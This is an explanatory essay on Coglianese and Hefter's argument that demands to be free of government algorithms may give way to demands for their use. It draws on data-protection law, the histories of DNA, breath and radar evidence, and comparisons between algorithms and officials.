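# Cary Coglianese and Kat Hefter on negative and positive rights to government algorithms

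## What the article argues and what it was answering

*From Negative to Positive Algorithm Rights* (2022), by Cary Coglianese and Kat Hefter, is an American law review article about algorithmic tools, the software that governments use to make or inform decisions about people. Such a tool might pick tax returns for audit or estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Most of the contested tools are built with machine learning, in which a computer fits a statistical model to many past cases. In much of the public argument over these tools, people demand to be free from them. Coglianese and Hefter argue that these demands may fade, and that people may one day insist that government use algorithms in decisions about them because the algorithms do better than officials would.

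Coglianese teaches law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania and heads its research program on regulation. Hefter is probably the Katelyn Hefter whose piece on workplace accommodations is listed in *Content Posted in 2022*, from the university's law school, Penn Carey Law. They wrote the article for "Algorithms and the Bill of Rights", a symposium of the William & Mary Bill of Rights Journal. Its live session was held online in March 2021, according to William & Mary's *Bill of Rights Journal's 2021 Symposium* (2021). The journal devoted its December 2021 issue to the symposium and, by the dates in William & Mary Bill of Rights Journal's *Volume 30 (2021-2022)*, printed this article in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT.

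### Negative and positive rights

A negative right obliges others to leave a person alone, while a positive right obliges somebody, usually the state, to provide something. In health care, a patient has a negative right if nobody may stop them from seeing a willing doctor, and a positive right if the state must supply the doctor. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) uses the same example to argue that many positive rights include a negative right. A state that owes someone treatment is also obliged not to block it.

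A negative algorithm right is a claim that government must not use an algorithm to make decisions about a person, or must offer a human decision-maker instead. A positive algorithm right is a claim that government must use an algorithm for such decisions because it does the task better.

The labels "negative" and "positive" fit a little awkwardly. An agency that must offer a human instead of an algorithm has to hire and train that human, so the supposedly negative right costs public money just as positive rights do. The two rights differ in which method of decision a person may insist on. Expense, the usual complaint against positive rights, therefore does not by itself favor the negative right here. A small agency might find it cheaper to run one good program than to keep a full staff of caseworkers for everyone who opts out of it.

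### A prediction, a moral claim and a legal claim

Readers can easily take three conclusions from the article: that people will come to demand that government use algorithms, that they would be right to, and that the law should let them enforce the demand. Any one of these can be true without the others. Patients have demanded useless medicines, so people can demand something that has no merit. An applicant wrongly turned down by a tired official may have had a good moral claim to a better tool without having heard of it. Even if everyone deserves the most accurate decision available, judges may be badly placed to choose an agency's software and order the agency to buy it.

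Coglianese and Hefter mainly make a prediction, and they hedge it. They write in their abstract that calls for a negative right "may dissipate over time", and that both ordinary people and the legal system may come to accept AI in government or even insist on it. They give no date or probability. In their introduction, they go slightly further and say the change could very well happen.

The moral claim is weaker still, because it depends on several conditions. If governments allow the tools to mature, qualified staff, audits and real oversight may come with them. The tools may then do demonstrably better than officials do now, which eventually "might well justify assigning a positive right to their use". This doesn't support a right to an algorithm today, and someone who thinks current tools are poor could accept it.

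Coglianese and Hefter are vaguest about the legal claim. "Assigning" a right sounds like something a legislature or court does, but their introduction describes the end point as an expectation that good government routinely involves AI. An agency could meet that expectation without any lawsuit. Coglianese still left the matter open two years later, when he reviewed Aziz Huq's work on the right to a human decision in The Regulatory Review. In that review, *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), he foresaw possible calls, in some instances, for "a moral or legal right to machine decisions".

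Coglianese and Hefter warn in the abstract that negative rights may only hamper the development of tools that could improve government, and this argument does apply to the present. Its strength depends on how such tools improve. If they improve mostly through use on live cases, a ban prevents most of that improvement. But if an agency can test a tool on its old files while officials continue to make the decisions, a ban on letting the tool decide hampers its development much less.

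### How the argument is built

The article has three parts, and each has to deliver something before the next can stand on it.

1. **Aversion.** Coglianese and Hefter begin with the activists and scholars who want to keep algorithms out of government. For the rest to follow, this aversion has to be of a kind that evidence can shift. Researchers use "algorithm aversion" for a preference for human decision-makers even where an algorithm performs better. Some opponents, though, object that a tool makes too many mistakes, and a better tool answers them. Others hold that a parent about to lose custody of a child deserves another person's attention whatever the error rates, and no gain in accuracy touches that.
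2. **Precedent.** They then turn to DNA analysis, breathalyzers and radar speed detectors, which met resistance at first and which government is now expected to use, in some cases by law. This shows that resistance can pass. To say anything about AI it must also show why resistance passed, and that algorithmic tools share whatever feature did the work.
3. **Conditions.** Last comes a set of factors that could carry AI along the same path. Here the authors need it to be realistic that agencies will meet the conditions, and they need the result to beat the human status quo, meaning the existing process run by officials, with its own errors, biases and delays.

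Precedents from policing, such as the breathalyzer, help predict whether people will come to accept government algorithms. They are almost no help in deciding whether government would owe anyone such a tool, because that depends on how the tool compares with the officials it would replace. The prediction and the conditional moral claim can therefore fail separately. The analogy with breathalyzers could be wrong and the moral claim could still hold. The prediction could also come true because the public likes new technology, even if the tools don't compare well enough with officials to justify a right to them.

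### The demands to be free from algorithms

When the article appeared, the bluntest demand for a negative right was to ban particular uses of algorithms outright. Facial recognition was the usual target. Many American cities and several states had banned or restricted it by January 2022, according to Temple Law School's *iLIT & NYU Response to White House AI Bill of Rights Initiative*. A ban removes the tool for everyone, including people who would have preferred it.

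Europe had something closer to an individual right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review, cites it as law that "explicitly enshrines a right to a human decision", but the full provision doesn't support so strong a claim.

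Article 22 covers only decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect the person in a similarly significant way, such as refusing a benefit but not sending a reminder letter. The decision must also be "solely" automated, which excludes tools that advise an official, as most government tools do, so long as the official really decides. European regulators require the official's part to be more than token. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, ruling that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender who receives it draws strongly on it. By the same logic, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever number the computer returns.

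Wholly automated decisions are still lawful where a contract with the person makes them necessary, where the person has explicitly consented, or where EU or national law authorizes them and lays down suitable safeguards. The last of these exceptions matters most for governments, because a state can pass a law authorizing its own automated decisions. Germany did so before the GDPR took effect. Its Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative decision where a legal provision permits it and an official would have had no discretion. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

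The GDPR mostly does not cover policing. A separate directive governs data that police and prosecutors process, with its own rule against solely automated decisions and its own exception for decisions that a law authorizes. Coglianese and Hefter take all their precedents from law enforcement, so the GDPR's negative right, the best known in Europe, does not generally apply there.

### The law by late 2026

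In October 2022, five months after the article came out, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It said people should be able to opt out of automated systems "in favor of a human alternative", where appropriate. This was the closest the American federal government had come to endorsing a negative algorithm right. A sympathetic opinion piece, Context's *AI Bill of Rights*, conceded that the Blueprint was "not enforceable in its current form", and it never became enforceable. In March 2024, a budget office memorandum required federal agencies to offer the opt-out, where practicable, for AI that affects people's rights. The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025 with one that drops the opt-out but keeps a chance of human review and appeal afterwards, when appropriate. The Blueprint is now an archived document of the previous administration.

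The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI by public authorities and regulates others. Since February 2025, it has barred authorities from running certain social scoring schemes and police from using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. It also bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people. The Act allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits, but imposes duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. People affected by these decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role, but they have no general right under the Act to have a human decide instead.

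Those high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a new timetable for them in May. The Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

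Article 22 is also up for revision, in a companion package on data law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Commission would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which such decisions are allowed. The text would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That change would mainly help banks, insurers and other firms, since agencies rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorizes. On 22 October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council had settled its negotiating position the day before and that talks with the Parliament come next. The original Article 22 applies until those talks finish.

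The United Kingdom has moved furthest from the restrictive approach. It kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. Organizations may now make significant decisions entirely by automation on most of the ordinary legal grounds for handling data. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome. The restrictive approach still applies to sensitive data such as health records, so a fully automated disability benefit decision that draws on medical evidence needs either explicit consent or a legal basis together with a substantial public interest.

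None of this gives anyone a positive algorithm right. Lifting a prohibition permits the agency to use the tool but does not require it to. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished a privilege, which leaves its holder free to act, from a claim, which puts somebody else under a duty. Suppose a British applicant has waited eight months for a ruling that a well-tested program could have produced in a day. Under the 2025 Act she cannot make the agency run the program. The only claim she can enforce about who or what decides her case is the right to call for a human if the agency does run it.

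Permission matters to Coglianese and Hefter's argument because tools that the law keeps out of use have little chance to mature as the two scholars hope. But the European changes are poor evidence that aversion is fading. The Commission aimed to cut compliance costs for business, and it presented the package as saving 5 billion euros by 2029, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. That could appeal even to people who still dislike automated government. The campaign group Liberties, in *Tech & Rights*, lists automated welfare decisions among its main concerns about the package and cites the Dutch scandal over them.

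## How DNA tests, breathalyzers and speed radar came to be expected

Coglianese and Hefter write in their abstract that DNA tests, breathalyzers and speed radar went "from initial resistance to a positive right that demands their use". Court rulings, statutes and other researchers' work are much stronger evidence that resistance faded than that a right emerged. All three technologies won acceptance, but lawmakers across the country gave individuals a claim only to DNA testing.

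### DNA analysis

Most forensic DNA tests today count short tandem repeats, places in the genome where a short sequence repeats a different number of times in different people. An analyst compares the counts in a crime-scene sample with a suspect's. If they clearly differ, the suspect did not leave the sample. If they all match, the analyst still has to estimate how often a stranger would match by chance, and the result also depends on nobody having mixed up the samples.

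Early critics challenged reported matches. In *People v. Castro* (1989), a New York judge accepted the underlying science but excluded a claimed match because the laboratory had not followed sound procedures. In 1994, Congress passed the DNA Identification Act, which had the FBI set quality standards for laboratories and proficiency tests for analysts. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, issued reports on forensic DNA in 1992 and 1996. They differed on what jurors should hear when police had found the suspect by searching a database of past offenders. *100 Years of the National Research Council* (Shooter, 2019) examines judges' use of these and other council reports.

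Prisoners also had reason to want DNA testing. An Illinois court convicted Gary Dotson of rape in 1979. His accuser took back her story six years later, but the trial judge found her original account more believable and kept Dotson in prison. In 1988, a DNA test excluded him as the source of the evidence sample, as the economists d'Este and Yuchtman (2026) recount in *DNA Laws and the Pursuit of Racial Justice*. It was the first time forensic DNA had shown that a convicted person was innocent.

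Few others could follow him at first. Many states had deadlines for reopening a case, and these had often run out before the test existed. A court could also decide that a new test on old evidence did not count as newly discovered evidence. In 1999 a Department of Justice working group recommended easier access to testing. Before that report, only Illinois and New York had laws on testing after conviction, but 40 states adopted one within five years and every state had one by 2013. Congress gave federal prisoners a similar right in the Innocence Protection Act of 2004. These statutes do create positive rights, since a prisoner who meets the conditions can get a court to order the test over a prosecutor's objection.

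In *District Attorney's Office v. Osborne* (2009), the Supreme Court declined, by five votes to four, to recognize a constitutional right to DNA testing after conviction. William Osborne, whom Alaska had imprisoned for sexual assault, had asked for a more accurate test than the one from his trial. He offered to pay for it, and the state admitted that the result might conclusively settle his guilt or innocence, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Supreme Court Rejects Due Process Right to DNA Testing After Trial*. Chief Justice John Roberts saw no need for a "free-standing and far-reaching constitutional right" that would take the subject away from legislatures and state courts, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Supreme Court rules DNA tests for prisoners not a constitutional right*. By then 46 or 47 states, depending on the count, had laws or rules on access to testing,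 but Alaska had no such law.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that acceptance grows into a stronger right. Roberts treated the spread of state laws as a reason for judges not to intervene, so the success of the statutory right helped defeat the claim to a constitutional one.

*Osborne* still left prisoners what the Court called "slim room" to sue, as quoted in the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*. A state that lets prisoners challenge their convictions with new evidence must give them fair procedures for doing so, and in *Skinner v. Switzer* (2011) the Court let a Texas prisoner sue on that basis.

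Ruben Gutierrez, whom a Texas jury convicted of capital murder over a 1998 killing, has sought DNA tests since 2010 on the victim's nail scrapings, a hair and several blood samples. He admits planning a robbery with two accomplices but says he never entered the victim's home. To get a test, a Texas prisoner must show that he probably would not have been convicted if the results had favored him. The Texas courts refused Gutierrez because a party to the robbery could be guilty of capital murder without going inside. They also held that the statute does not cover a test that would only show he was ineligible for the death penalty. In *Gutierrez v. Saenz* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he could challenge those limits in federal court, but it did not order a test. Rodney Reed, another Texas prisoner, won a similar ruling in 2023. Law360's *DNA Can Prove Your Innocence — If They Let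 You Test It* describes his decades-long effort to test the belt that prosecutors call the murder weapon as unsuccessful.

### What access to DNA testing achieved

Even a statutory right with conditions like these can free many people. Because states passed their DNA laws in different years, d'Este and Yuchtman could compare the change in a state's exonerations after its law with the change over the same period in states whose laws had not just changed. They then tested whether the effect differed by race. Their main sample was 190 people, 104 of them Black, who were wrongly convicted of sexual offenses before their state's law passed and were sentenced to life. Biological evidence often exists in such cases, and a long sentence leaves time to test it.

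Exonerations of Black prisoners in this group rose by nearly 200%. The increase was about 0.08 a year in each state, or between 50 and 60 people across the country over 15 years. Among other prisoners, exonerations that relied on DNA also rose, but total exonerations did not rise by a statistically significant amount. D'Este and Yuchtman think many of those prisoners would have got out by other means, such as exposing police misconduct, while Black prisoners had less access to good lawyers and a fair hearing. Before the laws, wrongly convicted Black prisoners in the data waited much longer for release than others did, but afterwards the gap nearly disappeared.

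The two economists used a simulation to estimate the prison time saved. For 78 Black prisoners still awaiting exoneration when their state's law passed, they estimated how long each would have stayed in prison at the old pace of exoneration, up to a limit of 39 years. On average, the prisoners would have served about 11 years longer than they did, or nearly 900 more years in total. More than 60% would have reached the 39-year limit.

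The study can count only innocent people who were eventually cleared. States also did not adopt their laws at random, although exonerations showed no unusual trend before adoption. The racial comparison is less secure than the main result. When d'Este and Yuchtman let the effects of innocence organizations and prosecutors' conviction review units differ by race, exonerations of Black prisoners still rose significantly, but the increase was no longer significantly different from that for other prisoners.

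Their claim that the laws freed over 10% of the wrongly convicted Black prisoners in this category is even rougher. They assume that 3% of about 15,000 such convictions, or 450, were wrong. The 50 exonerations would be a third of the wrongful convictions if the error rate were 1%, the lowest they cite, and under 7% if it were 5%.

The simulation is useful to Coglianese and Hefter because DNA testing already existed in the comparison period. By its estimate, about two-thirds of the DNA exonerations of Black prisoners in the sample would not have happened without the laws. Permission to use a good technology had not been enough, and an enforceable claim to it made a large difference. But the claim was only to evidence, and a court still had to decide what that evidence meant.

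### Breath tests

A breath tester measures the alcohol in air from deep in the lungs and multiplies it by a fixed ratio, usually 2,100 to 1, to calculate the alcohol in the blood. The true ratio varies from person to person, so the result is an estimate even when the machine works perfectly. American police began using breath testers in the 1930s, starting with the Drunkometer. In 1954, Robert Borkenstein of the Indiana State Police invented the Breathalyzer, which was easier to use, and its name became a general term for breath testers.

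Andrea Roth notes in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that judges were already struggling with "scientific gadgets" in the 1940s. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected Drunkometer evidence in *People v. Morse* (1949) because scientists did not yet generally accept the method. Breath tests gained acceptance with lists of approved devices, certified operators and regular checks against samples of known alcohol content. Legislatures also helped a great deal. In 1953 New York passed the first "implied consent" law, under which anyone who drives is taken to have agreed to a test and can lose their license for refusing. States later made it an offense in itself to drive above a set alcohol level, now 0.08% in nearly every state. To prove that offense, a prosecutor needs a measurement, not just an officer's opinion that the driver seemed drunk.

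These laws let the state demand a test from the driver. In *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), the Supreme Court let police require a breath test without a warrant after a lawful drunk-driving arrest, and let states punish refusal as a crime. The Court has not given drivers a matching right to demand a test from the police. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), it said that police have no constitutional duty to perform any particular test. Its example was a drunk-driving prosecution based only on an officer's observations, where the driver may tell the jury that a breath test could have cleared them. DNA testing in 2000 cleared Youngblood, the defendant in that case, of the sexual assault for which he had been imprisoned.

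State law sometimes gives drivers a little more. New York lets a person whom police have tested choose a physician to carry out another test. This statutory right arises only after the police have used their own device, and it is mainly useful for checking the government's result.

### Speed radar

Police radar sends out a radio wave and measures how much its frequency changes when it bounces off a moving car. The change is 2*vf*/*c*, where *v* is the car's speed toward the radar, *f* is the wave's frequency and *c* is the speed of light. At 24.15 gigahertz, a common police frequency, each mile per hour adds about 72 hertz. An officer can therefore check the unit with a tuning fork that vibrates at 3,600 hertz, which should produce a reading of 50 miles per hour.

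The physics of speed radar is old and simple, and courts accepted it early. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *State v. Dantonio* (1955) that prosecutors need not call an expert to prove the principle in every case. Problems with the equipment emerged later. In 1979, Miami defense lawyers challenged radar evidence in 80 speeding cases at once. According to Miami-Dade County's *Litigating Forensic Evidence*, they showed the court that radar had registered roadside houses and trees as speeding and clocked a telephone on a lawyer's desk at over 70 miles per hour. The judge threw out the readings and blamed many of the errors on poor design and manufacture.

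Judges at first trusted radar, then found that the devices were less reliable than the principle behind them, and asked for more before accepting their readings. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had already set conditions for radar in moving patrol cars in *State v. Hanson* (1978), including a trained officer and a check that did not depend on the unit's own internal calibration. Florida's statute now admits radar evidence only if the officer has completed a training course, the unit meets the state's design criteria, and the officer has independently judged by eye that the car was speeding.

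Drivers in most places can contest a radar reading but cannot demand one. Ohio comes closest to the positive right in the article. Its Supreme Court ruled in *Barberton v. Jenney* (2010) that a trained officer's visual estimate was enough to convict someone of speeding. The public reacted badly, and the following year the legislature barred speeding convictions that rest on an officer's unaided estimate. An Ohio driver can now insist that the state use a measuring device, although a stopwatch is enough. People demanded this because human estimates are prone to error, much as Coglianese and Hefter expect human error to prompt demands for AI.

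### Disputes after acceptance

These technologies remained controversial after courts accepted them. New Jersey began replacing the Breathalyzer with a newer machine, the Alcotest, in 2000, and defendants challenged its source code in *State v. Chun* (2008). According to a summary from the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, they argued that one formula gave extra weight to later breath measurements, another overcorrected for aging fuel cells, and a programming fault called a buffer overflow could make some results unreliable. New Jersey's Supreme Court allowed the machine but ordered changes to its software and a searchable database of results. Twenty defendants returned to court in 2013 to argue that the state had not complied, but they lost, according to Claims Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

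A decade of argument over the breathalyzers' code did not prevent the next problem, which was in their calibration. New Jersey's procedure required using a thermometer whose readings could be traced to national standards, and a police coordinator had allegedly skipped that step. The machines that the coordinator calibrated had tested some 20,000 people, according to Justia's *New Jersey v. Cassidy*. In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court threw out a conviction because the state could no longer show that such results were reliable.

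DNA analysis has changed more, because laboratories now work on samples that several people have touched. Software estimates how much better the mixture fits if the suspect contributed to it than if a stranger did. This is much harder than comparing two clean profiles, and success at the old task is little evidence of success at the new one. In 2016 a presidential science council found that studies had validated such programs only for mixtures of up to three people, with the minor contributor supplying at least 20% of the DNA, according to *Imwinkelried Materials*. In one case a court ordered prosecutors to disclose a mixture program's code, and a defense review found a function that could unpredictably change the result. The prosecution withdrew the evidence, the ACLU reports, but courts have continued to admit results from a rival program, TrueAllele, without disclosure of its code.

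Schneier (2021), in *Risks of Evidentiary Software*, relayed a proposal to let defense experts audit the code behind such evidence. In May 2026, Coleman was still asking, in *Human Confrontation*, whether automated evidence should trigger a defendant's right to confront witnesses. But these disputes are mostly about how to run the machines. After the thermometer scandal, New Jersey did not go back to relying on officers' sense of smell. This supports the article's prediction, because people can come to expect a technology while still arguing about its errors.

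### Measuring a fact and making a decision

A more basic problem with the historical analogy is that radar and breathalyzers measure things that exist whether or not anyone measures them, namely a car's speed and a driver's blood alcohol level. A technician can test either device against a known value, such as a gas prepared with a known amount of alcohol. Many government algorithms instead predict conduct, such as whether a defendant will skip court, or apply a standard over which reasonable people disagree, such as whether a home is safe enough for a child. An algorithm that assesses neglect can't be tested in the same way, because nobody can create a test case with a known amount of neglect.

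In *DNA and Distrust*, Abrams and Garrett (2016) distinguish genetic tests that establish who someone is from those that try to predict what will happen to them. They found that judges and legislators have often drawn a bright line at prediction while leaving identification almost unrestricted. Decades of comfort with DNA as proof of identity did not carry over to its use in prediction, so there is little reason to expect comfort with breathalyzers to carry over to scores that predict future crime.

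The best reply for Coglianese and Hefter is to compare algorithms with officials. A judge who sets bail also makes a prediction, and a caseworker who visits a home also applies a vague standard, usually without any calibration record. Coglianese and Alicia Lai make this comparison in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), asking "what will work better: human algorithms or digital ones". Predictions can also be checked across many cases. If a well-calibrated tool gives a thousand released defendants each a 20% chance of missing court, about 200 of them should miss it. Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) ends by raising the possibility of a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", and a tool can be calibrated in this sense even if the fact it predicts does not exist yet.

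Legislatures can also replace a judgment with a measurement. Drunk-driving laws once required a judgment about whether alcohol had impaired the driver. Legislatures replaced much of that judgment with a blood-alcohol limit, which was a policy choice, since most countries set theirs below 0.08%, as a report from Seton Hall Law School points out. They could do the same elsewhere, for instance by tying a disability benefit to a measured loss of lung function. Some government software is already close to measurement. French tax authorities have used it to find undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs, and an inspector who doubts the result can visit the property to check.

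This reply seems right to me about the comparison with officials, but it doesn't restore the whole analogy. A driver who distrusts a breath reading can ask for a blood test that same night, and a prisoner can have another laboratory examine the same DNA sample, but a defendant with a high risk score has nothing comparable to retest. If the judge jails them because of the score, nobody will learn whether they would have come back to court.

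## When an algorithm would be good enough to demand

Nobody can retest a single risk score, so trust in a risk-scoring tool has to rest on how the agency runs it and on its results over many cases. Coglianese and Hefter's conditions for a positive right to an algorithm cover both. They look for standardized tools with qualified staff, audits and oversight, and for evidence that the tools improve on what officials do now.

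### What the conditions guard against

Standardization guards against a tool that works in one office and fails in the next. If forty counties each buy a different program and adjust it themselves, claimants in thirty-nine of them can learn very little from a good test result in the other. But standardization also carries a risk, because a mistake in a shared program reaches every claimant at once, while a caseworker who misreads a rule harms only the people in their own caseload. An agency can, however, correct one program faster than it can retrain a thousand caseworkers.

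Qualified staff guard against misuse of a sound tool. New Jersey's breath tests came into question because a coordinator allegedly skipped a calibration step. A benefits office could do similar damage by entering income in the wrong field, or by reading a 20% risk of something as a prediction that it will happen. Audits catch errors that can't be seen in a single case. A wrongly refused claimant sees one refusal, and only someone with thousands of files can notice that refusals cluster among people with foreign documents.

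Oversight should stop officials from approving whatever an algorithm returns, but officials who overrule it freely can lose the accuracy that justified buying it. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, cite research on bail in which an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges, while the best 10% outperformed the algorithm. Letting every judge overrule it would probably make most judges' decisions worse, while letting none do so would waste the best judges' skill. Sunstein and Gaffe ask whether anyone could identify the best judges in time to treat them differently. Officials overseeing an algorithm may therefore do more good by deciding where to use it and when to withdraw it than by second-guessing individual results.

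A tool can meet all of these conditions and still do worse than the officials it replaces. If it refuses more eligible people than caseworkers do, excellent staff and annual audits would not give anyone a reason to demand it, so its improvement over caseworkers has to be shown separately.

### Testing a tool against officials

Coglianese worked out how an agency might show it with Alicia Lai, then a law clerk at a federal appeals court. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, tell agencies to ask first whether a task suits machine learning at all. They set four preconditions:

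1. **Resources.** The agency needs the money, expertise and computing power to build, test, maintain and oversee the system.
2. **A precise goal.** Machine learning optimizes something that a programmer has defined mathematically. "Fairness" has to become a formula, and so does the amount of accuracy the agency will give up for it.
3. **Data.** There must be many similar past cases in usable digital form. Paper files don't help, and neither do databases that no common identifier links.
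4. **External validity.** The past cases must resemble the people to whom the agency will apply the tool. A program that forecasts employment well in a stable economy may fail in a pandemic.

An agency need not meet these conditions perfectly, but Coglianese and Lai advise against automating a task that cannot meet them even minimally. Many public tasks have goals that are hard to state precisely. A child welfare agency wants children to be safe, but an algorithm has to be given a measurable outcome, such as whether a child enters foster care within two years. A tool could predict that outcome well and still miss neglect that nobody reports.

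If a task passes, the agency compares the tool with the human status quo. Coglianese and Lai would judge both on how well they do the task, how they treat the people directly affected, and how they affect society more widely. A tool may do better on one count and worse on another, so somebody has to decide which matters more. They suggest that the Postal Service could accept a few more sorting errors in return for much cheaper mail, but that a regulator looking for dangers on offshore oil rigs should not make the same trade. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, they considered calculating benefits minus costs but preferred a checklist of criteria.

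Coglianese and Hefter also suggest temporarily running a new tool alongside officials, publishing the validation data, and testing again after the switch, before the agency irreversibly loses its experienced staff. Much of the evidence they cite comes from weaker tests than this. Using past records, one study estimated that an algorithm could cut the jailing of defendants before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime, and another estimated that algorithms could help water pollution inspectors find up to 600% more violators. The bail researchers knew how released defendants had behaved but had to infer how jailed ones would have behaved, and they could not observe judges using the tool. Such results are a good reason to run a pilot, but they only weakly support a right to have the government use an algorithm.

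### A duty to deploy

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, makes a much stronger claim. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, defends "the right to demand and the duty to deploy" AI where it outperforms people, and says that the law should sometimes prohibit human intervention. Coglianese and Hefter predict that the legal system may come to demand AI, whereas Lobel wants lawmakers to start designing the demand now. She complains that they judge AI by its failures in absolute terms without asking how often people fail at the same work. She would compare machines and people on six points:

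1. current performance, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed;
2. how far each can scale up, and how many people get access;
3. how opaque each is, and how well anyone can explain its decisions;
4. how easily someone can detect a failure and trace its cause;
5. how much each can learn and improve;
6. how legal liability works for each.

The fifth point is an odd basis for a right. A tool's potential to improve may justify funding it, but a claimant whose case it decides this year faces its current error rate.

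Lobel's best precedent is in aviation. Aircraft may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation at high altitude if their instruments are accurate enough and an autopilot holds the altitude. This rule imposes a real duty to automate, although the pilots stay in the cockpit and instruments can measure altitude, as they can a car's speed.

Coglianese and Hefter find virtually no laws that require automation in decisions about people, but one of their examples comes close. They endorse Colleen Chien's argument that states should clear old criminal records automatically, so that people don't have to apply. Pennsylvania passed the first "clean slate" law in 2018, and computers there now search for eligible records so that the courts can seal them without a petition. People with such records have something close to a positive right to an algorithm. The software applies fixed legal rules,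 so its goal was precise from the start.

Elsewhere Lobel accepts contested evidence too quickly. She writes that research shows that shifting to tools such as COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, reduces overall racial bias. Coglianese and Lai, who also favor automation, note that ProPublica found signs of racial bias in the same tool. An agency permitted to use COMPAS could wait for researchers to settle the question, but an agency with a duty to deploy it might be breaking the law by waiting.

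### An invented example: 10,000 benefit claims

In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, 1,000 of them from people with unusual records, such as work in several countries. Officials and a tool each decide every claim, and senior reviewers then check the files and count the mistakes.

| Claims | Number | Officials' errors | Tool's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | 9,000 | 1,080 (12%) | 600 (6.7%) |
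| Unusual records | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 200 (20%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,200 (12%) | 800 (8%) |

The tool avoids 480 errors on ordinary claims and adds 80 on unusual ones, so it makes 400 fewer overall. It probably does worse on unusual claims because it was trained on past cases, few of which resembled them. This weakness is not visible in the average because ordinary claims count nine times as much. With the same results on ordinary claims, the tool could get 599 of the 1,000 unusual claims wrong and still have the better average, even though deciding them by coin toss would produce fewer errors.

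It makes more sense to give each person a right to whichever method does better for people like them than to give everyone a right to the tool, which is more likely to decide unusual cases wrongly. The same right would let one claimant insist on the tool and another on a human official. The agency would then send ordinary claims to the tool and unusual ones to officials, and would make 720 errors in all, fewer than with either method alone.

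This solution works only if the agency can recognize an unusual record before deciding the claim, and if it keeps enough skilled officials to handle the difficult tenth of its work. It also becomes less reliable as the groups get smaller. For 50 claimants, the same error rates would mean 6 mistakes by officials and 10 by the tool, a difference that could easily be chance. Many people belong to several groups, and the tool may do better for one and worse for another. No one can calculate a meaningful error rate for someone whose record resembles nobody else's.

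The table gives wrongful refusals and wrongful payments equal weight. Suppose 500 of the officials' errors were wrongful refusals, compared with 600 of the tool's. The tool would be more accurate overall but would turn away more eligible people. Taxpayers might then have reason to demand the tool, and claimants might have reason to refuse it. Coglianese and Lai would probably notice both problems, since they ask whether some users suffer disproportionate harm. Someone applying Lobel's six points would miss them unless they counted fairness between claimants as part of performance.

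### Will the aversion fade?

Claimants with unusual records would be right to avoid the tool, and public education should not change their minds. Whether aversion will fade, as predicted, therefore depends on why people object. Sunstein and Gaffe name five main causes: a wish to choose for oneself, moral or emotional unease, a belief that experts have knowledge an algorithm cannot have, ignorance of why algorithms do well, and a readiness to forgive people's mistakes but not a computer's.

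The wish to choose for oneself matters little here, since nobody decides their own benefit claim. Ignorance of how algorithms work looks easiest to fix. Sunstein and Gaffe cite a program that predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than friends and family could, and people became more willing to use it once they better understood how it worked. Moral unease is harder to change, and it may be strongest over grave decisions such as bail and asylum. Sunstein and Gaffe hope that good data would reduce it, but they also cite a finding that many people's preference for a human or an algorithm did not change after they received brief information. Unforgiving reactions to mistakes could remain a problem for any government tool for a long time, because even a very good one will make some shocking mistakes.

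Coglianese and Hefter expect recognition of human error to help. Noah Castelo's *Perceived corruption reduces algorithm aversion* (2023), another study that Sunstein and Gaffe cite, provides some support for this.

People may also rely on algorithms that they say they distrust. For *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) ran three survey experiments in late 2022 with 1,019 people who had experience in law enforcement or law, including lawyers, paralegals and judges. The researchers measured how much respondents used advice from algorithms and human sources when considering criminal justice scenarios. When predicting reoffending, respondents used an algorithm's advice more than advice from their peers or an experienced judge. When considering warrants based on facial recognition, they relied on the algorithm more than on eyewitnesses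 or anonymous informants. On sentencing, they gave an algorithm as much weight as a judge but relied most on prosecutors and an experienced probation officer. In their written answers, they still expressed misgivings about AI.

The scenarios were hypothetical, and the respondents would use the tools rather than face jail because of them, so the experiments are better evidence that officials will adopt algorithms than that the public will demand them. They also suggest a weakness in human oversight, because an official who voices doubts about a tool may follow it anyway.

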